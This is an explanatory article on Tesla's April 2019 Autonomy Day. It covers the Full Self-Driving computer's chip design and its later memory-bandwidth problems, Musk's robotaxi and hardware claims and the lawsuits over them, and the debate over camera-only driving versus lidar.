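# Tesla Autonomy Day 2019: the Full Self-Driving computer and the robotaxi forecast

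## The investor event of 22 April 2019 and its background

Tesla Autonomy Day, which the company called Autonomy Investor Day, was a presentation that the American electric carmaker Tesla gave to investors on 22 April 2019 at its headquarters, then in Palo Alto, California. For nearly three hours, chief executive Elon Musk and three senior engineers described the computer, software and business plan they intended to use to make Tesla's cars drive themselves. Anyone could watch the webcast.

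Musk made the claims people remember from the day. The trade magazine ECN (2019) reported him saying that every Tesla then in production had all the hardware necessary for full self-driving, including the computer. He also said that cameras and data from Tesla's fleet made it unnecessary to use lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. He forecast that robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver, would start work in 2020 and that Tesla would have more than a million of them on the road that year.

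### Speakers and purpose

Tesla first scheduled the event for 19 April. On 3 April, Tesla (2019) promised investors "a deep dive into our self-driving technology and road map" and test drives that would include features still under development. The event took place three days later than planned, on 22 April, and the webcast started 40 minutes late, according to the running commentary in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019).

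Pete Bannon, vice president of hardware engineering, spoke first about the chip inside Tesla's new Full Self-Driving (FSD) computer. Andrej Karpathy, senior director of artificial intelligence, then explained neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples, and how Tesla drew its examples from customers' cars. Stuart Bowers, vice president of engineering, talked much more briefly about the driving software that runs on the chip and uses the networks. Musk joined in throughout and presented the last part, which covered backup systems, the company's long-term plan and the robotaxis. CleanTechnica's writer, a Tesla owner and former programmer, found the hardware new and most of the ride-hailing plan familiar. He regretted that viewers at home saw so little of the system at work, since only the investors in Palo Alto got rides.

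In his opening remarks, transcribed in GuruFocus' *Tesla Inc to Host Autonomy Investor Day Transcript* (2019), Martin Viecha, the head of investor relations, explained why Tesla was holding the event. He recalled telling Musk and other executives about three months earlier, as they prepared for a call on the fourth-quarter results, that autonomous driving was where his view from inside the company differed most from what investors believed. He thought the gap understandable. For two years Tesla had talked mainly about raising production of the Model 3, its mass-market sedan, and investors had argued about little else, while engineers designed a chip and rebuilt the neural network for vision. The premise that outsiders underrated this work was Tesla's own, but the remark shows that the event was meant to change how investors valued the company, not to launch a product for immediate use.

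### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Much of the later argument about Autonomy Day depends on a distinction between levels of driving automation that the phrase "self-driving" obscures. SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, defines six levels. The names below come from its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a revision of a document first issued in 2014.

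| Level | SAE's name | What the feature does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers, or else brakes and accelerates | Drives and supervises |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Drives and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions | Takes over on request |
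| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drives under limited conditions | Need not take over |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drives under all conditions | Need not take over |

The main division in the levels of driving automation is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, a human does some or all of the driving, while from Level 3 the system does all of it when engaged, according to a summary by the American standards institute ANSI. A person using a Level 2 feature is still the driver, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must supervise constantly, as shown in the chart in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022). A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel must reach at least Level 4.

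Two details of the definitions matter for Tesla. First, a level describes the feature in use, not the car, so a car with every sensor and processor that Level 5 requires would still operate at Level 2 whenever its software needed a supervisor. Second, the level depends on the role the designers gave the human, regardless of how well anyone performs it. A system that drives for a month without a mistake is still driver assistance if its makers rely on a person to catch the next one. An automated system must handle those rare failures without a person's help.

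In April 2019 Tesla sold a driver-assistance system called Autopilot, which made more than 100,000 automatic lane changes a day. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), Bowers said that during these the driver could relax, keep a hand on the wheel and "just oversee what the car is doing". The best-known rival was Waymo, a self-driving company that grew out of Google. It had opened a ride-hailing service near Phoenix late in 2018, but only to people from an earlier test programme, and every car still had someone behind the wheel, according to the Associated Press' *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year*.

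### Three suppliers, and the hardware statement of October 2016

The FSD computer was the third main design Tesla had put in its cars. From October 2014, Autopilot ran on a chip from Mobileye, an Israeli specialist in driver assistance, with one forward camera, a radar and a ring of ultrasonic sensors. The partnership ended in 2016. Mobileye complained that Tesla was pushing the limits of safety, and Tesla replied that Mobileye had backed away after learning that Tesla was developing its own vision system. From October 2016, Tesla used a computer from the chip maker Nvidia with eight cameras and called the package Hardware 2. A revised version, Hardware 2.5, followed in August 2017.

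By then Tesla was already working on a replacement. In a 2018 results call, the company disclosed that it had been developing a chip in "semi-stealth mode" for two to three years. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, a timeline of Musk's statements on self-driving, uses this to date the start to about the summer of 2015. The result was the FSD computer, also known as Hardware 3. According to remarks collected by the technology site New Atlas, Musk told the investors that Tesla had switched the Model S and Model X to it from Nvidia's system about a month earlier, and the Model 3 about ten days earlier.

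Tesla's cars had an Nvidia computer, not one of Tesla's own, when the company first announced that its hardware was sufficient. On 19 October 2016 Tesla (2016) stated that all the vehicles it produced "will have the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a level of safety substantially greater than a human driver's. The hardware consisted of eight cameras with a view all round the car and up to 250 metres ahead, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward radar, and a computer with more than 40 times the power of its predecessor. Musk went further on a call with reporters, telling them that the hardware was fully capable of "Level 5 autonomy", The Drive reported.

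The same announcement described what the hardware could one day support and warned that new cars would at first have fewer features than older ones, lacking even automatic emergency braking until Tesla had calibrated the system. But a video released around the launch suggested that the technology already worked and only awaited validation. Fortune (2025) describes that video as staged and notes that Tesla has since taken it down. Some analysts were unimpressed by the hardware at the time. Michael Harley of Kelley Blue Book, a car-valuation company, said it was "actually not a challenge" to fit a new vehicle with such equipment, which he called essentially a collection of cameras, sensors, radars and processors.

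In 2018 Karpathy said that Tesla had trained large neural networks that the cars on the road could not run because their computers were not powerful enough. Tesla came to treat the new computer as a requirement for full self-driving. By the company's own account, then, its 2016 statement had been wrong about the computer. When Musk told investors in April 2019 that all new Teslas had the necessary hardware, he was repeating an assurance from two and a half years earlier, but it now rested on a different computer. He presented the hardware as one continuous design, saying that the whole system "has been designed to be a robotaxi since basically October 2016". That description fits the cameras, which stayed the same, better than it fits the computer. Tesla had at least allowed for the change by making the new board the same size as the old one, so that mechanics could swap it into Hardware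 2 cars.

### Forecasts made before April 2019

Musk had also been giving dates for years, and investors could check several of them by the time they sat down in Palo Alto. Inverse lists most of the following, and all of them had failed:

- In June 2015 Musk told shareholders that Tesla would achieve full self-driving within three years.
- In December 2015 he told *Fortune* that Tesla would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years".
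- In January 2016 he expected that within two years an owner could summon a car from across the country.
- In October 2016 he set the end of 2017 as the date for a drive from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch of the controls. He repeated the date in April 2017. In February 2018 he moved the drive to "three months, six months at the outside". It had still not taken place.

Other forecasts by Musk were still pending. At the TED conference in April 2017, he said that cars in which one could fall asleep were about two years away, which meant the spring of the investor day. In November 2018 he thought full self-driving would come in 2019. In February 2019, Newcomb (2019) reported in *Tesla's Self-Driving Cars Are Almost Ready to Pick You Up* that Musk expected Tesla to have the technology by the end of the year, though regulators might delay its release.

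These predictions do not all describe the same achievement, but the predicted wait shrank more slowly than time passed. It was three years in June 2015 and about one year in April 2019, almost four years later. Musk acknowledged part of this on stage, saying that the one fair criticism was "that I'm not always on time" and adding that he got things done in the end.

### Tesla's finances and the sale of shares and notes

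The presentation came two days before Tesla published its poor results for the first quarter of 2019. Tesla delivered 63,000 cars, down from about 91,000 in the previous quarter. In its letter to shareholders, Tesla (2019) reported a net loss of $702 million and a fall in cash from $3.7 billion to $2.2 billion. Much of that fall came from a $920 million repayment to bondholders. Cars still in transit also contributed, because Tesla had begun shipping the Model 3 to Europe and China and had delivered only half of the quarter's total with ten days left. Demand had also weakened, at least for the expensive Model S and Model X, whose combined deliveries fell to 12,100, about half their usual rate. On 22 April, investors already knew the delivery figures but had not yet seen the reported loss.

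Tesla's shares fell 3.9% that day, to $262.75. Reisinger (2019), in *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event*, took this as a sign that investors were "clearly skeptical", but the traders who set that closing price had probably not heard the robotaxi plan, which came last. GuruFocus gives the scheduled start as 6 p.m. Greenwich time, or 2 p.m. in New York. With the 40-minute delay, Bannon almost certainly began no earlier than 2:40, and the stock market closed at 4:00, with more than half of the event still to come.

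Musk had said several times in 2018 that Tesla would not need to raise more capital. Within days of the investor event he conceded that there was some merit in raising it, and on 2 May the company filed to sell shares and convertible notes (debt that its holders can exchange for shares), as Bloomberg's *Tesla Plans to Raise $2 Billion From Stock, Bond Offerings* recounts. Press reports such as Electrek's put the planned sale at up to $2.3 billion, assuming that the underwriters, the banks managing the sale, used all their options to buy more. Tesla then enlarged the offering, which closed on 7 May with 3,549,381 shares and $1.84 billion of notes, according to its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (Tesla, 2019). Transport Topics' *Autonomous Tech Could Make Tesla $500 Billion Company, CEO Elon Musk Says* gives a price of $243 a share, which means the stock raised about $862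 million and the whole sale about $2.7 billion. Tesla (2019) reported in its second-quarter letter that it kept $2.4 billion after costs.

Musk used the case he had made on Autonomy Day to help sell the offering. On 2 May two of the underwriters, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, held a private call for investors. Two people on the call told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Transport Topics, that Musk called autonomy a fundamental driver for Tesla and the key to a market value of half a trillion dollars. Electrek, citing CNBC's sources, reported that he also repeated much of what he had said the week before and described the existing businesses, including cars, as only a backstop of value. Tesla's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2019) was far more restrained. Its summary of the business mentions Autopilot but not robotaxis, and the company planned to use the money to strengthen its balance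 sheet and for general purposes.

Tesla may have held the event to prepare for the share sale, but this is an inference from the ten days between them and the state of the company's cash. Viecha's account suggests an older motive, since he dated his warning about investors' perceptions to around the end of January, before the bond repayment and the end of the bad quarter. But Tesla knew well in advance when its bonds fell due, and the two motives are compatible, because the more highly investors valued autonomy, the fewer shares Tesla would have to sell to raise the same amount. If Tesla hoped to lift the share price before the sale, it did not succeed. It sold the new shares for about 7.5% less than the closing price on 22 April.

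## The Full Self-Driving computer: design, dispute with Nvidia and later limits

On Autonomy Day Musk called the chip in the FSD computer "the best chip in the world" and told investors that the cars needed no further hardware. "All you need to do is improve the software," he said. Tesla published an unusual amount of detail about the chip, so engineers could test the first claim within months. Musk abandoned the second in January 2025, when he conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computer for people who had bought FSD. In December 2026 he said that a design fault had been slowing the chip's access to its memory.

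Tesla formed the design team in February 2016, eight months before its hardware statement. Bannon and another veteran chip architect, Jim Keller, led the project. Samsung made the chip in Austin, Texas, and the first working samples came back in December 2017, according to the *FSD Chip* entry in WikiChip, an online encyclopedia of processors. To save time and reduce risk, Tesla bought proven designs from other companies for most of the standard parts. Its own engineers designed the accelerator, a part built only to run neural networks, and put two on each chip.

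### The path of one camera image

A camera image reaches the chip as a stream of raw pixel values. An image signal processor reduces the noise and brings out detail in very bright and very dark areas. The image then goes into main memory, on the board outside the chip, and one of the accelerators copies it into its own 32 MB of SRAM, a much faster memory built into the chip. The network's weights, the numbers set during training, go into the SRAM too.

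WikiChip's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip* reports that convolutions made up 98.1% of the operations in the neural networks that Tesla's software ran on the accelerator in 2019, and deconvolutions, a close relative, another 1.6%. A convolution slides a small block of weights across an image, multiplies the weights at each position by the values beneath them, and adds up the products. The sum indicates how strongly that patch of the image matches a pattern, such as an edge. Each pattern has its own weights and produces its own map of sums, called an output channel.

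The accelerator does this arithmetic in a grid of 96 by 96 multiply-accumulate units. Each unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. One side of the grid corresponds to 96 positions in the image and the other to 96 output channels. Every clock cycle, the accelerator sends image values and weights across the grid, and each unit multiplies the pair it receives, so 96 units use each number at once. Without this sharing, according to WikiChip, even a terabyte per second of bandwidth would not keep the grid supplied.

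Completed totals leave the grid one row at a time. Other circuits then apply a simple mathematical function to them, convert them back to 8 bits and, where the network needs it, shrink the map by replacing groups of neighbouring values with their maximum or average. The results return to the SRAM as input for the network's next layer. After the last layer, the accelerator signals the chip's ordinary processor cores, which interpret the output and work out a plan for the car.

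Tesla's chip processed one image at a time to avoid delay. Data centres often feed a network images in batches, so that the chip can read each weight once and use it for the whole batch. In a car, the first image in a batch would become out of date while the chip waited for the rest. Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, who presented the chip at the Hot Chips engineering conference in August 2019, listed a batch size of one among their goals, along with keeping about 80% of the chip's capacity in use.

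Using 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values, saved both space and power. An 8-bit number needs a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one. According to WikiChip, adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point, uses about nine times as much energy as adding two 32-bit integers. Tesla converted its networks to 8 bits before sending them to customers, and kept the running totals in longer integers so the sums would fit.

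The board carries two of these chips in case one fails. Each has its own power supply, memory and operating system, and both receive the video from all eight cameras. Each power supply also runs half the cameras. The two chips plan the car's next move independently, and a safety processor checks that the plans agree before any command goes to the steering, brakes or motor.

### Peak speed and the previous computer

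The chip's peak speed follows from the size of the grid. Each unit performs two operations per tick, a multiplication and an addition, and the clock ticks two billion times a second:

9,216 units × 2 operations × 2 billion ticks = 36.9 trillion operations per second (TOPS)

Each chip's two accelerators provide a combined 73.7 TOPS, so the two-chip board provides about 147 TOPS. Tesla quoted 144 because it rounded each accelerator down to 36. Each accelerator reaches its peak speed only if it has a constant supply of data. When both chips process the same images as a safeguard, half of the board's computing capacity goes to duplicate work.

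The new computer processed 21 times as many frames per second as Hardware 2.5, its Nvidia-based predecessor. It drew 72 watts, about 25% more than the older computer's 57, and Bannon and colleagues put its cost at 80% of the older one's.

Accounts give the frame rate as either 2,100 or 2,300 per second because Bannon used both numbers on stage. He compared the new computer's 2,300 frames per second with the old one's 110, which gives the factor of 21. The lower number was for a single chip running an example network that needed 35 billion operations per frame. At 73.7 trillion operations per second, the chip could process about 2,100 frames per second. Either rate looked generous in 2019 because the car's eight cameras, at 36 frames per second each, produced only 288 frames per second. The computer therefore had room for networks several times as demanding as those Tesla was then using.

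### Nvidia's objections

Tesla's presentation compared its computer's 144 TOPS with 21 TOPS for Xavier, Nvidia's processor for cars. Nvidia responded the same week with a blog post, *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers*. In it, Csongor said Xavier's correct figure was 30 TOPS and objected to comparing a two-chip computer for full self-driving with a single chip intended for driver assistance. Csongor argued that Tesla should have used Nvidia's DRIVE AGX Pegasus for the comparison, which combined two Xaviers with two graphics processors and reached 320 TOPS.

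Nvidia was right about the numbers. Investors saw a seven-to-one lead over Xavier, but chip for chip Tesla's lead was about two and a half to one. Csongor gives 160 TOPS for each pairing of a Xavier with a graphics processor, which implies that the graphics processor contributed about 130. The FSD chip therefore did not have the highest peak speed of the chips available for the job.

Tesla answered that it needed a chip for one particular job. The first goal Bannon and colleagues listed was to "focus exclusively on Tesla requirements". The computer had to fit into existing cars, stay under 100 watts, and use parts cheap enough for Tesla to install two of everything. Pegasus, rated at about 500 watts, met none of those conditions, and in an electric car the computer draws its power from the battery that moves the wheels. Tesla's board delivered roughly 2 TOPS per watt and Pegasus about 0.6.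 This comparison somewhat favors Tesla, because its computer drew 72 watts when running 2019 software, while the 500 watts for Pegasus was a maximum rating.

Even on efficiency, the accelerator was only level with a new Intel chip, although the 4.9 TOPS per watt that WikiChip calculated for it was among the best of any chip then shipping. WikiChip also questioned how useful the design would be for other work. The claim that it was the "best chip in the world" is defensible if it means the best for running Tesla's 2019 networks in Tesla's 2019 cars. Csongor also pointed out that Tesla was already developing a successor, and took this as a sign that 144 TOPS was not enough. This objection mattered more to buyers who had just heard that only the software needed improving.

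### The concessions of 2025 and 2026

On a January 2025 call about Tesla's fourth-quarter results, Musk gave up the assurance. "We're going to have to upgrade people's hardware 3 computer," he said of customers who had bought FSD. The *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes the passage. He expected the work to be "painful and difficult", promised that Tesla would get it done, and said he was "kind of glad" that not many people had bought the package.

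In April 2026, he conceded outright that HW3 was insufficient for unsupervised driving, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026). Owners still had no date for a replacement. Before Tesla's results call that October, shareholders voted a question about free HW3 upgrades into fifth place on the list for management. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the head of investor relations read out nine questions, including some with fewer votes, but skipped that one. Nobody mentioned HW3 during the call.

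At the shareholder meeting in Texas on 3 December 2026, an owner asked why HW3's memory bandwidth was so low. Musk replied that HW3 had only about one-eighth of the effective bandwidth of AI4, the computer that succeeded it in 2023, when the design should have given it a third. He blamed a third party's design for the chip's network controller and likened the problem to a hardware defect, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). He did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the problem.

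Tesla's 2019 slides make this account plausible. Bannon and colleagues listed the memory controller and the on-chip interconnect, the wiring that carries data between parts of the chip, among the "proven industry" designs that Tesla had bought. Buying such parts helped them go from architecture to finished design in 14 months. If Musk is right, the fault was in a part that Tesla had bought because it considered it safe.

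### Why memory bandwidth limits large networks

The FSD chip's specified bandwidth was 68 gigabytes per second (GB/s). AI4's is 224 GB/s, or 3.3 times as much, which is consistent with the threefold gap that Musk said Tesla had intended. At the one-eighth ratio Musk gave, the FSD chip's actual bandwidth would be 28 GB/s, about 41% of its specification. WinFuture credits this calculation to Electrek. The 28 GB/s figure is inferred from Musk's ratio rather than measured, and it assumes that AI4 reaches its rated speed.

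Bandwidth matters because a large network does not fit in 32 MB of SRAM. The chip must fetch the weights from main memory in batches, each overwriting the last, and fetch them all again for the next frame. If the car runs one such network 36 times a second, each weight takes one byte, and the memory carries nothing else, the most weights the chip can read per frame is the bandwidth in bytes per second divided by 36.

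| Chip | Bandwidth | Readable per frame | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HW3, as inferred from Musk's ratio | 28 GB/s | 0.78 GB | 0.78 billion weights |
| HW3, as specified | 68 GB/s | 1.9 GB | 1.9 billion weights |
| AI4, as specified | 224 GB/s | 6.2 GB | 6.2 billion weights |

A network of 1.5 billion weights, for example, could run at up to 45 frames per second on the chip Tesla specified, but at fewer than 19 on the chip Tesla apparently got. Real limits are lower because camera images and intermediate results need some of the same bandwidth.

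Faster arithmetic would not help. The two accelerators on a chip can together perform 36.9 trillion multiplications a second, but at 28 GB/s only 28 billion new weights arrive each second. To keep the grids busy, the chip must use every weight about 1,300 times before discarding it. At 68 GB/s, about 540 uses would have been enough. When a network uses its weights fewer times than the required number, the grids stand idle for part of each frame, and the specified 144 TOPS has little bearing on how fast the car can respond.

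The small convolutional networks of 2019 avoided the problem. A convolution applies the same weights at every position in an image, so each weight fetched from memory is often used thousands of times. Such networks could also be small enough to stay in the SRAM, which supplies 384 bytes per tick, or 768 GB/s, to each grid. Even if the chip had fetched all the weights of a 20-million-weight network again for each of the 288 camera frames it received per second, the traffic would have been less than 6 GB/s. A chip with the fault could therefore have produced the 21-fold speed-up that Tesla reported, and engineers testing it on those networks might have noticed nothing wrong. Musk did not say when Tesla discovered the fault, so it is unclear whether this is what happened.

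IT之家 notes that Tesla had previously explained HW3's shortcomings by saying self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected. That explanation still applies, because a chip without the fault would still have had only a third of AI4's bandwidth, and customers' cars with AI4 still need a driver's supervision. The fault helps explain why HW3 fell so far behind AI4, but there is no evidence that a faultless HW3 could have driven unsupervised. The 2019 statement was wrong either way, because improving the software meant using larger networks, which needed different hardware.

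### What owners are offered

About four million cars have the computer. For now they run FSD v14 Lite, a supervised, reduced version of software written for AI4. Tesla began sending the next full version, v15, to cars in North America on 21 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), but only AI4 cars can run it. At the December meeting, Musk neither promised v15 to HW3 owners nor ruled it out.

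He did confirm that HW3 owners who had bought FSD would be able to transfer it to a new Tesla and get a discount on the new car. Tesla has not announced the amount, the conditions or a starting date. Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, describes the offer as a transfer or a discount, not both, and considers the retrofit Tesla announced in April practically dead. WinFuture likewise found no mention of a replacement computer at the meeting. It adds that Tesla has reportedly cancelled AI4.5, the most likely candidate for a retrofit board, because it also had memory bandwidth problems.

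By one estimate, only about 300,000 HW3 owners bought FSD, at prices of up to $15,000 in the United States. The offer has value only for those willing to buy another Tesla, whereas the January 2025 promise was to fix the car they already had. A group organised in the Netherlands has signed up about 9,500 owners from 42 countries, who are preparing legal action to recover the price of FSD and their cars' lost value.

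### The buyers' lawsuits

The main American case began in 2022 and concerns Tesla's 2016 statement that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving. The lead plaintiff, Thomas LoSavio, paid $8,000 for Tesla's driver-assistance packages with a Model S in early 2017. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to sue on behalf of other Californian buyers of FSD. The classes covered people who had bought it before Tesla introduced an arbitration agreement in May 2017, or who had later opted out of the agreement. They would therefore have excluded most people who bought an HW3 car with FSD, unless they had opted out.

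A class action requires that questions common to all the buyers outweigh those particular to each. Tesla argued that nobody could know which buyers had seen the hardware statement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, because Tesla sells its cars directly and does not use traditional advertising. The statement was on the Autopilot page of Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024, and that page was the main written source of information about FSD. The judge thought it reasonable to infer that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on FSD had read the statement.

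On 16 October 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court threw out that order. They held that the plaintiffs could not show that every class member had been exposed to the statement, and that what each buyer had seen raised too many individual questions, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. The plaintiffs have since asked the full Ninth Circuit to clarify the standard for such classes, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

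Musk's admissions in 2025 and 2026 strengthen the buyers' argument that the hardware statement was untrue, but they do not prove who read it, and the classes failed on that point. A defect in the chip might support a different kind of claim, since WinFuture observes that the law treats faulty hardware differently from a mistaken estimate of the computing power a task needs. It would then matter a good deal when Tesla learned of the fault and whether it was still selling FSD for HW3 cars at the time.

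## Cameras and fleet data instead of lidar: the argument and the evidence

"Lidar is a fool's errand, and anyone relying on lidar is doomed," Musk told the investors. He called the sensors expensive and unnecessary and, according to CleanTechnica, predicted that every rival would drop them. He was making three claims that need different evidence: a car can drive itself without lidar, lidar costs too much, and companies using it will fail. Even if cameras are enough, a company that uses lidar can still succeed, and a sensor too expensive for a family car may be affordable on a taxi.

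Most of the industry disagreed with Musk. Waymo and General Motors' Cruise, which the research firm Navigant ranked as the leaders, relied heavily on lidar, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Autonomy Day highlights Elon Musk's vision for a full self-driving future*. Investors had put more than $1 billion into about 50 lidar startups in three years. But the startup Wayve had just shown a car that drove itself without lidar.

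### The case against lidar

Karpathy reminded the investors that they had driven to the event using their eyes and brains, not lasers. Engineers design signs, traffic lights and lane markings for human sight, so a self-driving car must be able to interpret images whatever other sensors it has. Lidar measures the distance to a set of points. Karpathy argued that software cannot tell from a few points whether an object in the road is a plastic bag or a tyre, which require different responses. It also cannot tell whether a cyclist glancing backwards is about to merge, or whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone. In the transcript *Tesla Autonomy Day 2019*, he calls lidar a shortcut that produces fast demonstrations but avoids the harder problem of visual recognition.

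Musk said that once a company had solved vision, its expensive lidar hardware would be "worthless". He did not object to lidar for other uses, and had led the development of one that SpaceX used for docking with the space station. If a car needed a sensor that emitted its own signal, he preferred radar, whose longer wavelengths pass through obstructions that block light.

Karpathy's examples show that a car needs vision, but they don't settle whether a car with good vision would also benefit from a separate measurement of distance. The answer depends on how well cameras can measure distance.

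### How cameras recover distance

A lidar pulse takes about 667 nanoseconds to reach an object 100 metres away and return, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres at any range. Lidar also works in the dark because it supplies its own light. A camera records only the colour and brightness of the light arriving from each direction, so software has to infer the distance.

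One method compares two views. A nearby object shifts more between them than a distant one, and for two parallel cameras the relation is:

distance = focal length in pixels × gap between cameras ÷ shift in pixels

Between the images from two cameras half a metre apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away shifts by 50 pixels and one 100 metres away shifts by 5. If the software underestimates each shift by one pixel, it places the near object about 20 centimetres too far away and the distant one 25 metres too far. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance.

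A moving car can also estimate distance by comparing successive frames from one camera. Karpathy showed a street that Tesla had reconstructed in three dimensions from six seconds of video. Even a single image contains clues, such as converging lines and the familiar sizes of vehicles, and a neural network can learn to use them from examples with known distances.

Tesla obtained some of those examples from the cars' forward radar. The radar measured the distance to a vehicle, software attached that number to the vehicle in the camera image, and the network learned to predict it from the image alone. Karpathy also described training without labels, in which the network estimates the depth of every pixel in a video and is penalised for estimates that are inconsistent from one frame to the next. He said the only way to be consistent was to be right. This overstates the method, because video from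 a single camera does not by itself fix the scale of a scene, and a car ahead that matches the camera's speed barely changes in the image, just like a very distant object.

Research from the months before the event gave Tesla's argument some support. In *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation*, first posted in December 2018, Wang, Chao and colleagues at Cornell University estimated depth from a pair of cameras, converted it into a lidar-like cloud of points, and ran detection software written for lidar on the result. On KITTI, a standard collection of road scenes, this raised the accuracy of camera-based detection within 30 metres from 22% to 74%. Much of the earlier gap between cameras and lidar had therefore come from how software represented depth, not from the images. But the depth network was trained on lidar measurements, and real lidar was still more accurate, especially at longer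 range. In a follow-up later in 2019, the Cornell group used a cheap four-beam lidar to correct the cameras' depth estimates for distant objects.

### The fleet-learning loop

Karpathy spent more of his talk on training data than on depth perception. A neural network learns about roads from examples, and one trained mostly on straight motorways may predict straight lanes on a curving street. It also needs examples of tunnels, snow, construction sites and debris, which Tesla could look for using hundreds of thousands of customers' cars. Miller writes in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that by 2019 Tesla had collected over a billion miles of driving with Autopilot, compared with about 10 million miles for Waymo.

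The process, which Karpathy called the data engine, worked as follows:

1. Tesla trains a network on labelled images and installs it in cars.
2. Software in the cars flags possible mistakes, for example when the network is uncertain or the driver intervenes, and sends the images to Tesla.
3. Engineers add the case to their tests and ask the fleet for more images like it.
4. People label the new images, or software labels them from what happened next.
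5. Tesla retrains the network and runs the new version in "shadow mode", in which it makes predictions in customers' cars but does not control them.

Tesla uses the errors found in shadow mode to retrain the network. Karpathy gave the example of detecting cut-ins, when a car in the next lane moves in front of the Tesla. His team requested recordings of these lane changes from Tesla's fleet. Since each recording showed the outcome, software could go back to an earlier moment and label the other car as one that would cut in 1.3 seconds later. This could produce about half a million labelled images without human labellers. The network learned from these images which signs mattered, such as a car's angle, its sideways movement or a flashing indicator, without a programmer writing a rule for each.

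Tesla then ran the cut-in network in shadow mode. In one clip, the network predicted that a car touching the lane line would cut in, but the car stayed in its lane. The fleet returned false alarms like this one and cut-ins the network had missed, and Tesla retrained the network on both. After several rounds, the team was satisfied with the balance of errors and let the network influence driving. Customers had received the first version about three months before the event.

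Musk said, more loosely, that everyone was training the network all the time, with Autopilot on or off. In Karpathy's account, the cars supplied selected recordings and his team did the training. The selection depended on a person or software detecting a problem. By 2021 Tesla had written 221 triggers for collecting clips, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

Other companies hoped simulated driving would make up for their smaller fleets. Tesla also used simulation extensively, but Musk told investors that relying on it was "fundamentally grading your own homework", according to New Atlas. He argued that engineers can prepare a car only for situations they have thought to simulate. As an example of a situation he had not known existed, Karpathy showed a truck carrying a truck that carried another truck. This is a good argument against using simulation as the only source of data,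 but a weaker one against using it to vary real events. A developer can rerun a near miss thousands of times with the pedestrian a step closer, which nobody could safely do on a road.

### Why other developers combine sensors

The case for several sensors also starts from rare events. In 1995 a camera-guided car developed by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns drove itself for 95% of a 1,600-kilometre journey, but it needed several video frames to judge the distance to a car that suddenly cut in. Ten years later, Stanford University's car Stanley won a desert race for driverless vehicles by combining lasers, a camera and radar. Miller writes that when dust obscured the lasers and camera, the radar could still register metal obstacles.

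Combining different types of sensors is valuable because they fail for different reasons. If cameras miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters and lidar misses it once in 1,000, both miss it only once in 10 million, provided the failures are unrelated. The real gain is smaller because some conditions, such as dense fog, impair both, and the software must decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree. But even a much less accurate second sensor can remove most of the first one's dangerous errors.

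Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) reports that Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made this case in August 2026. He accepted that cameras were reasonable for driver assistance or for roughly matching a human driver. For a car that must be far safer than a human, he said, weak sensing makes safety gains level off "way too early". Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times more work. Waymo processes the data from each type of sensor separately before combining them. In a dust storm in Phoenix, its lidar detected a pedestrian who was barely visible to the cameras.

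Karpathy had also told investors that the last few nines of reliability would be the hardest. The two sides differ over what causes the remaining failures. More fleet data should help if a car misinterprets a clear image, but training cannot recover a pedestrian whom glare or dust has removed from the image. A camera-only car can still slow down, as a careful human would, but only if it recognises that its view is poor.

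### Fewer sensors and crashes in poor visibility

Tesla began removing radar, which Musk had preferred to lidar, from its cars in mid-2021. It began removing ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances, in October 2022. Karpathy defended the removal of radar in 2021 by saying that the camera-only system had higher precision and recall than the one that combined sensors, meaning that a larger share of the objects it reported were real and it missed fewer real ones. This was Tesla's own comparison, and averages like these can improve while performance in rare conditions gets worse.

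In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into FSD after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian in Arizona. By March 2026 the regulator had identified nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Investigators found further crashes in Tesla's responses in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

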